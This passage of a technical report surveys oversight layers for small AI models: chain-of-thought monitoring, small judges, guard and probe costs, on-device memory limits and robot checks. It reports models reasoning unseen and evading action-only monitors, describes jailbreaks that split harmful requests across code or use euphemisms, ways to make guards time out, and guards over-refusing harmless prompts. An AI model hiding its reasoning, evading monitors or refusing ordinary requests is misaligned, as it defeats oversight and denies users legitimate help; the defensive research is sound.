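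One of these properties is a model's need to write down its working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without any written steps. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take a strong student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40. An overseer that reads a model's reasoning misses any work the model does without writing it down.

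When instructed to, recent models could control what they wrote in their reasoning better than earlier ones, though this was still difficult over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without instruction. In simulated tests with weak protections, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that had access only to their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

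Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and lowering it is the main aim of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes to model architecture had the same effect. The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by draganover, gathers further evidence of the link with perplexity. If the link holds, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because the improvement that makes a model more capable also makes its written reasoning less necessary.

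The evidence on control over written reasoning is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that larger models in two open-weight families had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off at larger sizes, and that control fell quickly with further training after pretraining. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, a common form of that later training, and training on model-generated data can increase control. The effect of later training probably depends on what it rewards. Wang and colleagues also describe the abilities to control written reasoning and to work without it as imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that can work without writing may still write down what an overseer needs.

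Training can also make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its final output. This stage improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had been made harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been altered in this way. Whether it would work on the largest models is not yet known.

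These findings are mildly encouraging for small governed models. A small model generally predicts text less well than a large one of the same generation, so it probably has to write down more of its working on a hard task. But developers often switch off written reasoning in small models to save time, which leaves the overseer no reasoning to read. The overseer also has to understand that reasoning, and small guard models did worse on reasoning traces than on prompts, as an earlier section described.

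### Small models as judges

A small overseer may be weaker than its target and also weak in absolute terms, near the floor of the line that Engels and colleagues fitted. Some organisations have to use one anyway because they can't send confidential records to an outside service.

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four models as judges of regulatory compliance, all running on one laptop. The 49 test cases, each a prompt and a response, covered privacy, transparency, human oversight, manipulation and prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). For each case, the judge answered four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response admitted its limitations. Dussert ran the test with the questions in three orders.

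Agreement is the share of answers that matched the expected ones. Consistency is the share of judgements in which the judge's stated reason clearly supported its score, measured on a separate set of 864 judgements per model.

| Judge | Parameters | Agreement | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 60.2% | 92.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 69.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| Mistral | 7B | 51.5% | 92.7% |

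Mistral, the largest judge, was the most consistent and the least accurate. Its explanations nearly always supported its scores, but its answers were about as accurate as coin tosses. Its agreement on each of the five topics was also exactly the same in all three question orders, as would happen if it gave the same answer to every question regardless of the response. Dussert did find that small judges tended to answer "compliant" by default when the format was a plain true or false.

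Gemma had the opposite problem. It was right about two-thirds of the time, but its reasons often didn't clearly support its scores, mostly because they were ambiguous rather than contradictory. An operator who chose a judge by its consistency, which is easy to measure without knowing the right answers, would have chosen the worst one on these results.

The other judges were sensitive to question order. Phi-4-mini's agreement fell from 71.9% in the original order to 60.7% in one of the others, and its agreement on privacy fell by 25 points. A judge whose verdicts depend on question order is a poor basis for automatic blocking. Assigning each topic to the judge that had done best on it raised agreement to 72.6%, but Dussert chose the judges using the same cases that produced this score, so some of the gain may be overfitting.

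Dussert also reports a correlation of −0.39 between the size of the four models that wrote responses and the average compliance score those responses received. This correlation does not measure the judges' accuracy. The averages ranged only from 0.913 to 0.928, and the same unreliable judges assigned the scores. With four models and no real relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 60% of the time. Dussert describes the figure as indicative only.

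The judges' own accuracy shows no clear trend with size either. Agreement falls with size across all four, but without Mistral the correlation would be positive. The models also come from four developers, so training could explain any of the differences. Dussert estimates the uncertainty for a single topic at 15 points or more either way, perhaps 30, and outside experts have not yet validated the expected answers. The study gives good reason to test a small judge on known cases before relying on it, but no basis for predicting which size will do best.

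### When the overseer is the larger model

When the governed model is small, its overseer can be more capable than it is. A clinic could put a 4-billion-parameter assistant on its tablets and have a much more capable model on its own server review anything that affects a patient's treatment. But the most capable model in the world can only have an equal or weaker model as its overseer.

Engels and colleagues leave this case out of their analysis of chains, because a trusted overseer that is already stronger than its target doesn't need a chain. Such an overseer can still fail. By the Elo formula, one with a 400-point advantage in the game fails once in eleven attempts, which may be too often if the action is a prescription. The formula gives only a rough idea of the error rate, because a small assistant's errors are mostly unintentional, unlike the attacks in these games.

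Backdoor Code gives some reason to expect weaker models to be easier to oversee, since weaker attackers more often failed to produce a working flaw. The fixed guard in Naik and colleagues' experiment also helped a weaker model more than a stronger one. But the weaker model had more failures to fix, so the larger benefit may not be due to the capability gap.

The overseer has to be better than the governed model at the judgement in question, and having more parameters doesn't guarantee that. In Dussert's test, the 7B Mistral was a less accurate judge than the 3.8B Phi-4-mini. A larger overseer also needs enough information about the situation. If it sees only the assistant's summary of a patient's record, for example, it may approve a mistake that it could easily have recognised from the record itself. Cost is another constraint, because running a larger overseer on every answer can cost far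 more than running a small governed model.

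## What a layer costs relative to the model it governs

An overseer can add a little compute to a system or use more than any other part of it, depending on its size relative to the model it governs. A written procedure of 1,300 tokens adds the same amount of reading for any model, and a rewrite makes the governed model generate another answer, so both take less compute when the model is small. The code in a gate or checker takes almost no compute, whatever the model's size. But a guard model needs as much compute to read a small model's answer as to read a frontier model's.

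### The basic ratio

To process one token, a language model does roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Suppose a guard with *g* active parameters reads the same *T* tokens that a governed model with *m* active parameters processes. Then

**overhead = 2gT / 2mT = g / m**

An 8-billion-parameter guard adds 8/32, or 25%, to the compute of a model with 32 billion active parameters. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it adds 8/3, or 267%, so the whole system needs 3.7 times as much compute as the model alone. The table shows the figures for other sizes. Its first column matches the active parameter count of Kimi K3.

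| Guard | Over 104B active | Over 32B active | Over 8B | Over 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.6% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 20% |
| 4B | 3.8% | 12.5% | 50% | 133% |
| 8B | 7.7% | 25% | 100% | 267% |

The ratio leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. It also treats reading and generating as equally expensive. A model can read the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time, so a generated token takes more hardware time, and providers usually charge more for it. If a generated token costs *r* times as much as one the model reads, the formula becomes

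**overhead = (g / m) × (R + rK) / (N + rM)**

Here *N* and *M* are the lengths of the prompt and the answer, *R* is the number of tokens the guard reads, counting repeats, and *K* is the number it generates. In a hypothetical example, the prompt has 200 tokens, the answer has 800, and *r* is 5.

| What the 8B guard does | Over 32B active | Over 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the prompt and answer once | 6% | 63% |
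| Reads them once and writes 250 tokens of reasoning | 13% | 143% |
| Starts again from the beginning after every 100 tokens of the answer | 31% | 330% |

A guard that only reads uses much less compute than the basic ratio suggests when the governed model writes a lot. In this example, reasoning before the verdict more than doubles the guard's compute, and needlessly reprocessing earlier tokens at each check multiplies it by five. The guard can avoid most of this repetition by storing its intermediate results and processing only the new tokens. A guard that checks every tool call an agent makes has the same problem, because it may have to read a growing history dozens of times.

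### Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented large deployment started close to the 25% in the first table. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trained two guards on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One read the user's input, and the other read the output as the model produced it. Both came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons.

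Sharma and colleagues estimated that the guards added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on API prices and 1,000 real exchanges that averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Because most of the tokens were input, a guard saves little by only reading text. At *r* = 5, its relative cost would be 89% of the basic ratio on these exchanges, compared with 24% in the invented example.

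In automated tests, the guards cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement describes as not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first made the system more expensive. Attackers had learned to scatter a harmful question across pieces of computer code, or to have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that neither the input nor the output looked harmful by itself. A guard that read both together was harder to fool but cost 50% more. They then reduced the cost with a cascade. Its average cost is

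**expected cost = cheap check + share passed on × costly check**

In the first cascade, a smaller model checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a model roughly three times its size. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per check, the expected total is 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433. The smaller model accounts for 77% of that, so even if it passed on nothing, the total would only fall to 0.333.

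The final version therefore replaced the first check with a linear probe on the governed model's own activations, so only the second check processes the text separately. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check. With a first check that uses almost no compute, the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of 0.433, and the reported saving was also about eightfold. The second check is a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For traffic that reaches it, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe's score slightly more weight.

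| System | Compute, oldest = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One guard reading both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guards | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last three systems had so few serious vulnerabilities that their rates can't be ranked with confidence, but there is no sign that the ones using less compute were weaker. The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single guard, but only part of that saving came from the cascade, because a newer second-stage model with better engineering would have cut compute threefold by itself.

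The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, during which the system ran in the background without blocking anything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Compared with the older system in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less.

Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The second check uses the same amount of compute whichever model it guards, so it would be a bigger share of the compute for a smaller model such as Sonnet.

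### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a similar system for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its cascade treats prompts that score below a lower threshold as harmless and those above an upper threshold as attacks, and a language model judges the rest. The cascade therefore skips this compute-heavy check for blatant attacks as well as for obviously harmless prompts.

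The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. On a weighted error score that penalises false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, the probe scored 2.64% and Flash scored 2.04%. A cascade of the two had a lower error than either. The paper gives two figures for the share of prompts the cascade sent to Flash at its best setting, 8% and about 3%. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone also had a lower error than Flash. The formula implies that this cascade sent at most about 2% of prompts to Flash, if those prompts were of ordinary length. The margins of error are wide and overlap at most settings.

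Long inputs caused the most trouble. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts with a harmful request before, after or between long stretches of code. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
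| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a million tokens leaves a short harmful request with almost no effect on the result. Taking the highest score instead avoids this, but a very long harmless prompt is then more likely to produce a high score by chance. The selected probe is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. It averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which reduces both kinds of error. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

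A cascade also misses any attack that its first check, the probe, confidently passes as harmless, because the language model never receives it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

### What a probe costs on a small model

In theory, probes add very little computation at any model size. For each token, a linear probe that reads every layer does about 2*Ld* operations, where *L* is the number of layers and *d* is the number of activations in each. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give an example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, which comes to about 377,000 operations. A separate 4-billion-parameter guard model would need 8 billion operations per token.

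A standard transformer, the design behind nearly all these models, has roughly 12*d*² weights in each layer. The probe's share of the governed model's compute is therefore about

**2Ld / (2 × 12Ld²) = 1 / (12d)**

The share is 0.002% when *d* is 4,096 and 0.008% when *d* is 1,000, a typical value for a model with about half a billion parameters. It rises as models shrink but stays negligible.

Real systems lose more time than this because the software has to collect the activations, run extra steps on the processor and report the scores. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, measured that loss on servers. Its guard combines activations from several layers of a Qwen model without changing the model's weights. The version in the table also keeps a running memory of the answer so far, and its loss of speed is for inputs of 4,096 tokens.

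| Governed model | Active parameters | Output speed lost | F1, text prompts | F1, text responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8B | – | 83.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9B | 1.5% | 83.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 3B | 2.0% | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 10B | 1.7% | 85.1 | 85.7 |

Neither the cost nor the accuracy changed much with size. Qwen3Guard, a separate 8B guard, scored 81.4 to 83.4 on the same prompts, depending on the version, and 83.0 to 86.6 on the responses. Serving a second large guard model raised the total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the governed model alone.

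The 35B model best shows how much a guard slows small models, because it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. Before the software optimisations in *PGuard*, all three versions of the guard slowed this model more than the others, by 3.7% to 5.3%. This may be because each check adds a roughly fixed delay, which is a larger share of the total time when the model is fast. The models also ran on different numbers of processors, which could explain some of the difference. A developer who attaches a probe to a small model without similar optimisations might therefore add several percent of overhead, far more than the arithmetic suggests but far less than a separate 8B guard would add.

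*PGuard* was much less selective than Anthropic's system. Its versions flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of prompts in two collections of supposedly harmless text. It covers many more kinds of harm, but a first check with that many false alarms needs a second check. In a test of such a cascade on jailbreaks, the second check raised the overall score from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely by removing false alarms.

### What a small model's activations contain

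A probe can only use information that the governed model represents. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how this information changes with model size in 20 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes for six tasks, including recognising false statements, harmful requests and jailbreaks. Each test set pairs nearly identical texts, such as a true statement and the same statement with a wrong answer, so a probe can't succeed by detecting suspicious words.

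Their measure of error is the chance that a probe gives the harmless or true text in a random pair of examples the more suspicious score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. For recognising false statements with Qwen2.5 models, the error of the all-layer probe after a million training labels followed

**E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)**

where *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each doubling in size multiplies the error by 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B.

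Smaller models also need more labels. To get halfway from guessing to its best performance, a probe needed 8,200 labels on the 0.5B model and 240 on the 72B model. With *D* labels, the fitted error is

**E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)**

The table shows what this formula gives at three sizes. It typically misses the measured errors by about 0.03, and by 0.115 at worst.

| Training labels | 0.5B | 3B | 32B |
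|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

A team with 1,000 labelled examples could build a mediocre probe for the 32B model, but one for the 0.5B model would be little better than guessing. More labels greatly improve the 0.5B model's probe, but it never performs as well as the 32B model's. A simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token needs fewer labels to approach its own best performance, so it may suit a team with little data.

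Error fell with model size in all five families, but at different rates. Each doubling in size multiplied error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Error also fell with size on all six tasks, so small models knowing fewer facts doesn't fully explain the pattern.

This seems to conflict with *PGuard*'s nearly constant scores from 8B to 122B, but differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Wu and Wei built new test sets because probes on a 7B model scored almost perfectly on several public sets with only 32 labels, which left little room for a larger model to do better. A small model's activations may therefore be enough to catch blatantly harmful requests but not to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that differs by a word or two. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) gives an idea of how small a probe can be when the governed model is large. On Gemma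 3 27B, a linear probe with 5,377 parameters reached an F1 of 86.9 on one public test, and a probe about 250 times bigger reached 88.2.

Activations are easier to access in small models than in frontier ones, because anyone who runs an open model can read its activations, while a company that uses a closed model through an API usually can't. But even an update to the same model may require a new probe, and *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier studies usually tested probes only on the model version they were built for.

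### Probe cascades and small guards compared

If a probe on a 3B model forwarded 5.5% of traffic, the same share as Anthropic's probe, a cascade would cut the compute for an 8B guard from 267% of the model's own to about 15%. But a weaker probe has to forward more harmless traffic to catch the same share of harmful requests. The table uses the basic ratio and ignores the probe's own compute. Its last row is for an encoder the size of Na's LeanGuard.

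| Layer | Over 32B active | Over 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 8B guard reads everything | 25% | 267% |
| Probe passes on 5.5% to the 8B guard | 1.4% | 15% |
| Probe passes on 20% to the 8B guard | 5% | 53% |
| 395M encoder reads everything | 1.2% | 13% |

Neither Anthropic nor Alibaba tested a cascade on a model this small, and Google DeepMind doesn't publish the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it's unclear which of the two middle rows is more accurate. The 8B guard also has to stay in memory even if it rarely runs, which matters most on a phone.

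Over a 3B model, the small encoder adds about as much overhead as the more favourable cascade. The encoder needs no access to activations, and a developer can keep it when the governed model changes. The cascade sends doubtful cases to a larger guard, which is worthwhile if those cases are long or hard to interpret. For a small model, a single small guard is probably the better choice on short, plain prompts, where Na's encoder matched guards many times its size.

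## Choosing layers for phones, robots and local machines

On a phone, a robot or an office computer, the model shares a fixed amount of memory with its guard and all the other software. The guard also adds delay and uses battery power, and one that runs on a server needs a network connection. These limits rule out some layers, however well they work.

### A memory budget

For example, on a device with 8 GB of memory, the weights of an assistant with 3 billion parameters take 1.5 GB at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. The table adds four choices of guard, counting weights only.

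| Guard | Guard's weights | Assistant and guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5 GB |
| 86M classifier at 16 bits | 0.17 GB | 1.67 GB |
| 1B guard at 4 bits | 0.5 GB | 2.0 GB |
| 8B guard at 4 bits | 4.0 GB | 5.5 GB |

Real models need somewhat more. Google's 4-bit memory figures for Gemma 4, for example, are 12% to 14% higher than this arithmetic gives.

A model also needs working memory, mainly to store two sets of numbers (keys and values) for every token it has read. A 3B model with 28 layers that stores 1,024 keys and 1,024 values in each layer, at two bytes per number, needs 2 × 28 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 115 KB, per token. A conversation of 4,096 tokens then takes 0.47 GB. An 8B guard with 32 similar layers would need another 0.54 GB to read the same conversation.

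Suppose the operating system and other apps take 4 GB. The assistant and its working memory take about another 2 GB, which leaves 2 GB. The classifier and the 1B guard both fit, but the 8B guard is about 2.5 GB too big.

A device can keep a large guard in storage and load it only when needed. Apple does something similar with its largest on-device model, announced in June 2026. The model has 20 billion parameters, which would take 10 GB at 4 bits each. They stay in flash storage, and the model uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Flash is too slow to swap weights at every token, so the model selects parameters at the start of a prompt and reselects them only occasionally. If a guard and the assistant had to be swapped in and out of memory, the user would have to wait at each swap.

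Energy use is harder to estimate, but it probably rises roughly with compute, so an 8B guard could use more energy than the 3B assistant it checks.

### What each option gives up

Rules and format checks use almost no memory or power and work offline, but they can't check meaning. They can still help a small model a lot, as the completion gates did for a 2B model. On a phone, a check that only blocks an answer takes less computation than one that makes the model write it again. Apple's *Foundation Models* documentation describes a built-in feature that constrains the model's output to a data structure defined by the developer.

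Removing a function takes even less computation than checking it. An assistant that can draft messages but not send them needs no guard against sending one to the wrong person, although the user has to press "send". Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) suggests similarly limiting inputs by having users choose from a list of prompts instead of writing their own. The developer then controls everything the model receives, but users can't ask for anything that isn't on the list.

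A small local classifier works offline and can judge meaning to some extent, but it is less accurate than a larger one, especially on long or indirect text. A guard on a server can be much larger, but it needs a connection, adds network delay, and receives text that the user may have chosen a local model to keep private. For example, the filter described in Microsoft's *Content filter* documentation rates text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. Microsoft says the filter doesn't store prompts or answers, but the text still leaves the device. A local check that forwards only doubtful cases, as in a cascade, would send less text to the server.

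Delayed review of logs fits more easily within all four limits. The device can wait until it is charging and on Wi-Fi, then have a large model read the day's actions. Delayed review can't prevent mistakes, so it suits those that someone can undo, such as putting photos in the wrong album, but not mistaken payments. The logs are also sensitive, and someone has to decide how long to keep them.

Human approval needs no second model and works offline, but it takes up the user's attention. If a phone requires approval for every step, the user will probably learn to tap "yes" without reading. Approval works better when limited to a few actions that have serious consequences and that the user can judge from the screen, such as paying a named person a stated amount.

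### Combining defences

These options can be combined, but using more of them usually takes more memory. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) compared combinations of defences by security, usefulness, memory and delay. They tested 15 defences, including guards on prompts, guards on answers and changes to the prompt, and recommended a combination for each of three priorities. The table also includes their smallest guard alone.

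| Choice | Defences | Parameters added | Cut in attack success | Change in usefulness | Change in delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest guard alone | 86M classifier on the prompt | 0.09B | 54.0% | −0.8% | – |
| Memory-limited | 86M classifier and 7B guard on the prompt | 7.1B | 86.7% | −9.6% | −0.02 s |
| Usefulness first | Two guards on the prompt, two on the answer | 35.1B | 94.6% | −7.8% | +0.48 s |
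| Security first | Two guards on the prompt, a change to the prompt, three guards on the answer | 43.1B | 97.4% | −9.2% | +2.16 s |

The cut is the average percentage reduction in attack success across five kinds of attack, and usefulness is how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests. The memory-limited choice uses about a sixth as many parameters as the security-first one, but leaves about five times as much of the original attack success (13.3% against 2.6%). It also shortened the average response time slightly, probably because it blocked some requests instead of answering them. The timed requests were all harmless and should have been answered, so the shorter time isn't really an improvement.

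The 7B guard for "memory-limited" settings would not fit on the phone in the budget above. At 4 bits, it would need 3.5 GB, and about 2 GB was left. The security-first guards would need more than 21 GB. Luo and Han measured the delays with Llama 3 8B on an H100, a data-centre processor, so a phone would be slower.

The 86M classifier does fit, and it cut attack success by about half with almost no loss of usefulness. Adding the 7B guard cut the remaining attack success by about 70%, but the two together lowered usefulness by 9.6%, the same as the 7B guard alone. A developer with room for both might still leave the 7B guard out of an app that few people would try to misuse.

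Luo and Han repeated the test on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 harmful goals from another collection. The memory-limited choice cut attack success by 90.4% and 84.8%, and the security-first choice cut it by 100% and 96.3%. The memory-limited choice did better on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusing 1.2% of them while the security-first choice refused about 8%. It did worse on ordinary requests, where it lowered usefulness by 6.3% and 10.1% while the security-first choice barely changed it.

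The results cover only single-message attacks. Luo and Han selected the attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, so attacks aimed at a particular guard may succeed more often. Luo and Han did not report results for the 86M classifier alone on the two newer models.

### A guard family with an edge version

Guards of around 1 billion parameters could fill the gap between that classifier and a 7B guard. In July 2026, Astroware released a guard with 0.8 billion parameters for "edge" use and another with 4 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, their weights would take 0.4 GB and 2 GB. All the results below are Astroware's own.

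*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 90.9 for its 0.8B guard on seven public sets of prompts, compared with 87.0 for the best rival, a 7B model. The 0.8B guard missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The 4B version scored 92.1, only 1.2 points higher at five times the size. What the extra size improved is unclear because two tables conflict. One shows misses falling to 7.7% and false alarms rising to 4.7%, while the other shows misses at 9.6% and false alarms falling to 3.5%.

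Astroware also reviewed 1,420 errors by its guards and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful, such as a request for a plan for world domination. Correcting the labels lowers the 0.8B guard's miss rate to 3.1%. Some of the examples are convincing, but Astroware judged the labels by the same policy it had used to train the guard, so the corrected rate partly measures how closely the guard's outputs match its developer's judgments.

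For a guard on a phone, the user's language matters more than any of these differences. In Astroware's multilingual test, the 0.8B guard flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The 4B guard still flagged 60.7% and 52.6%. A Hindi speaker would find an assistant behind either guard almost unusable, although the average score looks excellent. The 0.8B guard also flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts in this test, about five times its rate on the seven English benchmarks, according to the model card for Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*.

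Long text requires extra computation because the small guard reads at most 1,200 tokens at a time. It divides longer text into overlapping windows and flags the whole text if any window looks unsafe. By default, each window starts 256 tokens after the previous one, so a 10,000-token document needs 36 windows, and the guard processes over four times as many tokens as the document contains. Each additional window is also another chance for a false alarm. If nine separate windows each had an independent 4.3% chance of a false alarm, about a third of harmless documents would be flagged.

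An "edge" guard isn't necessarily built for phones either. Astroware specifies a graphics processor with at least 16 GB of memory, twice the total memory of the device in the budget. The uncompressed weights need only about 1.6 GB, so a phone version seems feasible, but a developer would have to compress the guard and test it again. The guard checks only prompts, so an agent that can act on a phone would still need limits on its actions.

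### Guardrails that come with the device

Many developers don't choose a guard, because the operating system supplies one with its built-in model. Apple's standard on-device model has 3 billion parameters. Apple says it uses separate guardrail models for different languages but doesn't give their sizes, so developers can't tell how much of the device's memory these models use.

Apple's guardrails check the developer's instructions, the user's prompt, the model's tool calls and its output. If they block something, the app receives an error. Developers have to add any safeguards specific to their app, such as an allergy warning on recipes, a list of forbidden words or their own classifier. Apple compares the combined layers to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which a problem gets through only if the holes line up. A second layer helps most when it works differently from the first, because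 two layers with the same blind spot would miss the same problems.

Developers can choose a more permissive guardrail setting for tasks such as summarising a user's text, but a reply on Apple's developer forum, in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, warns that the model may still refuse. The setting also applies only to plain text. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer describes a snooker app in which the guardrails block "Tell me about Judd Trump", a request about a professional player. The permissive setting fixed the problem when the app asked for plain text, but not when it asked for structured data to fill in a player's card. So a developer who uses Apple's limit on output format, which is very useful with a small model, has to accept the stricter guardrails.

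A system guardrail can also change without any change to the app. Another developer reports in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* that previously working requests began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5. Individual complaints show that an app developer may be unable to fix a false alarm, but not how often false alarms occur.

Microsoft gives developers finer control over the filters for Phi Silica, its model for Windows PCs. The *Phi Silica transparency note* describes filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and the *Phi Silica platform card* says that developers can set which levels of severity to allow. Microsoft's *Content moderation* documentation lists "medium" as the default, and a stricter setting, "low", returns only text rated 0 or 1. This control is useful because a guard's threshold can affect its results more than its size does.

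### Checks between a robot's plan and its movement

A robot's guard has less time to act than a chatbot's, and the robot may not be able to undo its mistakes. Qin and colleagues place most of their checks between the planner, which may be a language model, and the software that moves the robot. The planner can request only skills, such as "grasp object", from a fixed list, and each skill has a description of its risks and the permissions it needs.

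1. The planner asks to grasp the cup.
2. The governance layer checks that the robot may use this skill in this room.
3. It then checks the details of the request. It can allow it, change it, refuse it or ask a person. Here it allows the grasp but lowers the force and speed.
4. The robot starts to move, and the layer monitors force, speed, position and the people nearby.
5. Someone walks up to the robot. The layer pauses the movement and waits until a person approves continuing.

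Changing a request is especially useful with a small planner, because a slower grasp, unlike a refusal, needs no new plan.

In simulation, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started. Once the robot was moving, the layer detected only 61.3% of violations. The robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% for systems that checked only before the movement. Detection rates ranged from 75.8% when a skill failed to produce its expected result to 24.8% when a person came too close. The last figure is low because the layer monitored for people in only one of four settings, the one for shared spaces.

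The 61.3% results mostly from how Qin and colleagues set up the simulation. They gave the four settings detection probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.6. When they varied the probability from 0 to 1, the detection rate rose from 0% to 96.4%. The simulation therefore shows how the layer responds once it detects something, but not how well real sensors would detect it. The layer also never refused a permitted action, which Qin and colleagues attribute partly to the simulation's unusually clear distinction between permitted and forbidden actions.

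The checks before a movement took 0.47 microseconds on average on a desktop processor, and each monitoring step took 0.26. On a real robot, passing messages would take much longer than the checks. Qin and colleagues estimate 100 to 500 microseconds per call, which is at most 5% of a 10-millisecond control cycle but up to half of a 1-millisecond one.

They therefore advise against this kind of layer for reflexes such as avoiding a collision, which belong in the robot's controller or hardware. The layer also doesn't suit models that turn camera images directly into continuous movement, because they produce no separate request to check. For those models, the layer would have to limit the movement itself, for example by capping the arm's speed or keeping the arm inside a fixed area.

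### When the guard doesn't answer

A guard can fail to respond because the phone has lost its signal, the server is busy or the guard has crashed. The system can then fail open, which lets the action go ahead unchecked, or fail closed, which stops it.

Suppose a server guard catches 90% of harmful requests but is unreachable 5% of the time. If the system fails open, the guard catches 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of harmful requests. If it fails closed, users lose the assistant 5% of the time. Failing open may be acceptable when the harmful requests are accidental. But someone who wants a harmful answer from their own phone can switch off the connection, and then a system that fails open gives no protection. They could also send a very long text to make the guard time out, so the system should treat a timeout as a missing verdict rather than as "safe".

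A developer can decide in advance what should happen for each kind of action. The table gives some examples.

| Action | If the guard doesn't answer in time |
|---|---|
| Summarise the user's own notes | Go ahead with the local checks and review the log later |
| Answer an open question | Use the small local classifier with a stricter threshold |
| Delete files | Move them to a folder from which the user can restore them |
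| Send a payment | Hold it until the guard returns |
| Move a robot arm near a person | Stop the arm in a safe position |

A robot needs other safe actions besides stopping. Qin and colleagues make their system fail closed by default, but acknowledge that halting can itself cause a failure when time is short. For example, a robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil is still dangerous. Its controller has to be able to put the pan down or back away from people without help from the guard, the planner or the network.

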